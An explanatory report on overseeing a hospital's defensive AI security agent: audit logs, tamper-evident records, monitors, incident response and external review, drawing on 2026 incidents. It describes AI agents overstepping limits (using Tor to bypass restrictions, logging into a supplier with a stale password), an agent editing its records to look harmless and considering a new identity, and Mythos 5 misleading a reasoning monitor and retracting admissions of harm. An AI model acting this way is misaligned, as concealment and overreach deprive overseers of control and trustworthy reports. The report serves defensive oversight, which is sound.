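            03:27  isolated again; officer approved (record 0034)
AGENT'S REASON (unchecked)
            "Probable theft of patient records. Isolating source."
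```

The agent kept to its remit, but the theft resumed within a minute of the isolation ending. If the record had stopped at 02:20:06, the reviewer would have counted the night as a success. With the full record, the hospital can fix the cause, for example by setting the gate to page the officer again ten minutes before an isolation expires.

The record gives the threshold as a number because the threshold changes with the busiest hour of the past 90 days, so a reviewer who recalculated it in March could get a different answer. A patient thief could also raise it. If the thief sends the supplier 7,400 records in an hour, just under its threshold of 7,500, the threshold rises to 37,000. A reviewer who can compare the old and new numbers might notice the increase.

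The gate should also record the requests it refuses, as it does in testing.

### Why the agent must not touch the record

In the British tests, AISI found that one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly challenged the malicious code it had submitted. The agent also considered continuing under a new identity. This may be unusual, since Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents. But a reviewer can't tell in advance whether an agent would alter its records, and an attacker who has taken over a defensive agent has an obvious reason to alter them.

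ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any log-deletion request for inspection. At the hospital, the gate would write the records and send them to a separate machine where records can be added but not changed.

The hospital can also make tampering detectable by giving each record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If somebody changes record 31, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in record 32. To hide the change, the culprit would have to recalculate every later fingerprint. If the hospital sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor each night, it can detect this by comparing its records with the auditor's copy.

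Fingerprints don't reveal actions that the gate never recorded, but the reviewer can look for these by comparing the gate's records with the network switch's own log. A disconnection that appears only in the switch's log means that something reached the switch without going through the gate.

### How the 2026 breaches came to light

| Breach | What brought it to light | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
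| AISI's test agents | General network monitoring | Up to three days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Staff gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer | About seven months |
| The false police tip | Anthropic found it and told the police | More than two months |

AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site where it was submitting code. If it had used an ordinary connection, it might have carried on for longer.

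Anthropic started looking for breaches only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the evaluations ended.

Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set that also had access. One of those contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, found the same four incidents, and found nothing else of similar or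 worse severity. (That leaves room for milder cases. Anthropic disclosed the false police tip the following month.)

The first search missed the January incident because nobody had included its transcript in the set to be searched. A hospital could easily make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it searched its records for the word "supplier" and read only the results. It is safer to number every request at the gate and start the audit from the complete list.

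The scale also explains why companies use AI to check AI. Reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts by hand, at one minute each, would take about 153,000 hours, or more than 70 years for one full-time reviewer. But a person can read every request from a hospital's agent, which makes only a few a night.

### The monitors that Anthropic tested

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents.

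| Monitor | Result |
| --- | --- |
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Filters in Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5, caught the others |

These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of known incidents, and Anthropic introduced the live monitors in response to those incidents. A test on incident transcripts also can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt legitimate work, which matters a great deal to a hospital.

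The most useful result is the monitor's failure to catch the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. The monitor failed because it could see this explanation. It accepted the claim and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a remedy. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. The model could read the evidence correctly, but its own earlier reasoning apparently got in the way.

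Questioning the agent afterwards isn't conclusive either, because its answers can vary considerably with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

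Human reviewers can make the monitor's mistake too. Anthropic now says its July report relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Even so, an agent's reasoning can be useful evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, which was some of the best evidence against the model. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its newer techniques, such as reading a model's internal activity, mostly because researchers have more experience interpreting what a model writes.

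But the hospital's reviewer should look at the traffic, the action and its effect, and decide whether the action was justified, before reading the agent's reason. If the agent wrote that the supplier had confirmed the transfer, the reviewer should look for the supplier's message. An automated monitor could work the same way, with one copy given only the evidence and another given the agent's reasoning as well. A person should review the case when their verdicts differ.

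### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026 the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA published voluntary advice on agents that exceed their limits. The advice uses "super intelligence" (SI), now the US government's preferred term for AI.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) calls such an event an SI control incident. The agent must have taken significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and these must have compromised limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly. The definition doesn't require harm to outside parties. In May, Raunak and Cihon's slides for a NIST workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), had proposed a narrower draft category for AI misuse and malfunction, which required harm. If an agent looked around the supplier's server and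 changed nothing, that would probably count as an incident under the October definition, but it might not have under the May draft.

The definition leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked, for example with instructions planted in a log. In this report, overreach includes those cases. At 3 a.m. the duty officer won't know whether an attacker tricked the agent, so the hospital needs one emergency procedure for both cases.

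The agencies also cover near-misses, in which no control incident happened but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. A refused request for the supplier's password could well count as a near-miss.

There are ten practices in five stages. The right-hand column applies them to the hospital.

| Stage | Practices | At the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready | Rehearse switching the agent off |
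| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors | Send the gate a forbidden request each month and see who notices |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; stop the activity | Save the records before wiping anything |
| Recover | Strengthen containment before restarting | Restart with fewer powers |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public | Telephone the supplier |

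Much of the preparation is ordinary security advice, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network destinations, but some is specific to agents. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently, and should put the scope and any rules of engagement in the agent's instructions. They should also write a policy that sets out in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and use software to enforce it.

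Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies now rely almost entirely on AI for this because of the volume of data. The hospital can follow this advice more easily than the companies can.

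The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents with little supervision, and said only that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. NSA (2026) went further in its announcement, urging every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices. Most of them apply to a hospital. The main difference is that a laboratory can stop an experiment at little risk to anyone, while a hospital that stops its defensive agent may have no overnight monitoring.

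### Stopping the agent and calling the supplier

Suppose a configuration error leaves the old stored password accessible to the agent, which uses it at 2:40 a.m. to look around the supplier's server. Ten minutes later, an alert wakes the officer.

To stop the agent, the officer should have the gate refuse all its requests and cut its machine off from the network. Asking the agent to stop is not enough, because Mythos 5 quickly drifted back to its earlier behaviour after reminders. The machine should stay switched on, because turning it off could erase evidence held in its memory. The officer must also stop any helper agents.

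Blocks and isolations that the agent has already made should stay in place until a person has reviewed them, because one of them may be stopping a real thief. AISI ended all its related runs and cut off internal access to its most capable models, which was sensible for a testing organisation. The hospital, however, needs something to replace the agent, such as the fixed firewall rule that slows large transfers to unfamiliar destinations.

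To revoke the agent's access, the hospital cancels its signing key and every credential it could reach. Deleting the hospital's copy of the supplier's password won't help if the agent saved its own copy, so the supplier has to change the password. Staff should also search for accounts, files and scheduled tasks that the agent left behind. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left on the site.

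The hospital should tell the supplier about the intrusion, because the supplier probably won't learn of it any other way. The notice should include the account name, the times, and a list of what the agent opened. The American memorandum on private cyber operations requires companies that exceed their limits to stop and give notice immediately, and the hospital should be as quick.

Reporting quickly makes mistakes more likely, especially about why an agent acted, as in Anthropic's July report. At 3 a.m., the hospital can safely report that its agent logged in at 2:40 and opened 14 files, but it should wait to explain why.

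The hospital has to remove the agent's route to the password store, and test that the route is gone, before restarting the agent. Adding a sentence about the supplier to the written remit would achieve very little, because the remit already forbade the login. The hospital could restart the agent with only its powers to watch and alert, restore blocking after a few weeks without problems, and restore isolation later. Anthropic did something similar with its training, most of which resumed after several weeks, while some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them.

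Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart an agent, after hearing about the risks. At a hospital, those risks should include the risk of leaving the agent off. A narrower remit will let through some thefts that the old one would have stopped, so whoever signs it should also set a date to review it.

### Review by outsiders

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the incident period and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. AISI also planned a METR review and was still settling the scope when it published its report.

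Anthropic's staff found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR, so the review was useful before it had properly begun. People tend to check their files more carefully when they expect an outsider to read them, and the outsider may ask for files that nobody else thought relevant.

The arrangement runs for eight weeks at first and can continue only if both sides agree, so the company under review could in principle end it. But Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

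Critics quoted by Johnson think the large AI companies rely too much on a few little-known nonprofits and ask why they don't hire established incident-response firms. These firms know how to trace an intrusion and preserve evidence, but they probably have less experience working out how a model's reasoning led to one. For an incident like Mythos 5's, it seems better for both kinds of reviewer to work together.

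Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its analysis. A hospital can't publish logs that contain patient data, but it can give an outside reviewer access under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer should choose which records to read, and should report to the hospital's board rather than to the head of information security, who is responsible for the remit and would be receiving an audit of their own decisions.

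### When exceptions become the rule

An agent's remit can widen through exceptions, without anyone rewriting it. The duty officer at the hospital may raise the limit on isolations for a shift or let the agent repeat a block within 24 hours. Each exception may be sensible, but a reviewer who checks each month only that every action was approved will not notice that the remit has widened.

A better test is to check each month's actions against the remit as the owner signed it, ignoring all exceptions, and count how many would have failed. Suppose the monthly counts are 3, 5, 8 and 12, and the owner renews the remit unchanged at the end of February. The other columns give the chance of a count at least that high if the underlying rate had not changed.

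| Month | Exceptions | Chance, compared with the month before | Chance, compared with December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December | 3 | | |
| January | 5 | 18% | 18% |
| February | 8 | 13% | 1.2% |
| March | 12 | 11% | 0.007% |

No single month looks odd beside the one before it, but by March the officers are approving four times as many exceptions as in December. The reviewer should therefore always compare with the signed remit. (The percentages assume that exceptions arise independently and that December's count was typical. One bad night could produce five at once, so a high count is a reason to read the records and proves nothing by itself.)

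Reading the exceptions should show what kind of problem the hospital has. If all 12 exceptions in March were for the same backup job, the remit is out of date, and the owner should change it openly. If officers gave no reasons, they may have stopped checking. Anthropic had a similar problem when automated monitors flagged some of its model training environments as faulty. Reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning. The hospital could require officers to write down a reason for each exception, and send the third exception for the same reason to the owner.

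Counting exceptions will miss some of the ways an agent's remit can widen. For example, when staff relabel a computer "no clinical use" in the equipment register, the agent may then isolate it. The reviewer should compare the register with the copy from the day the owner signed the remit, and ask a nurse about the differences.
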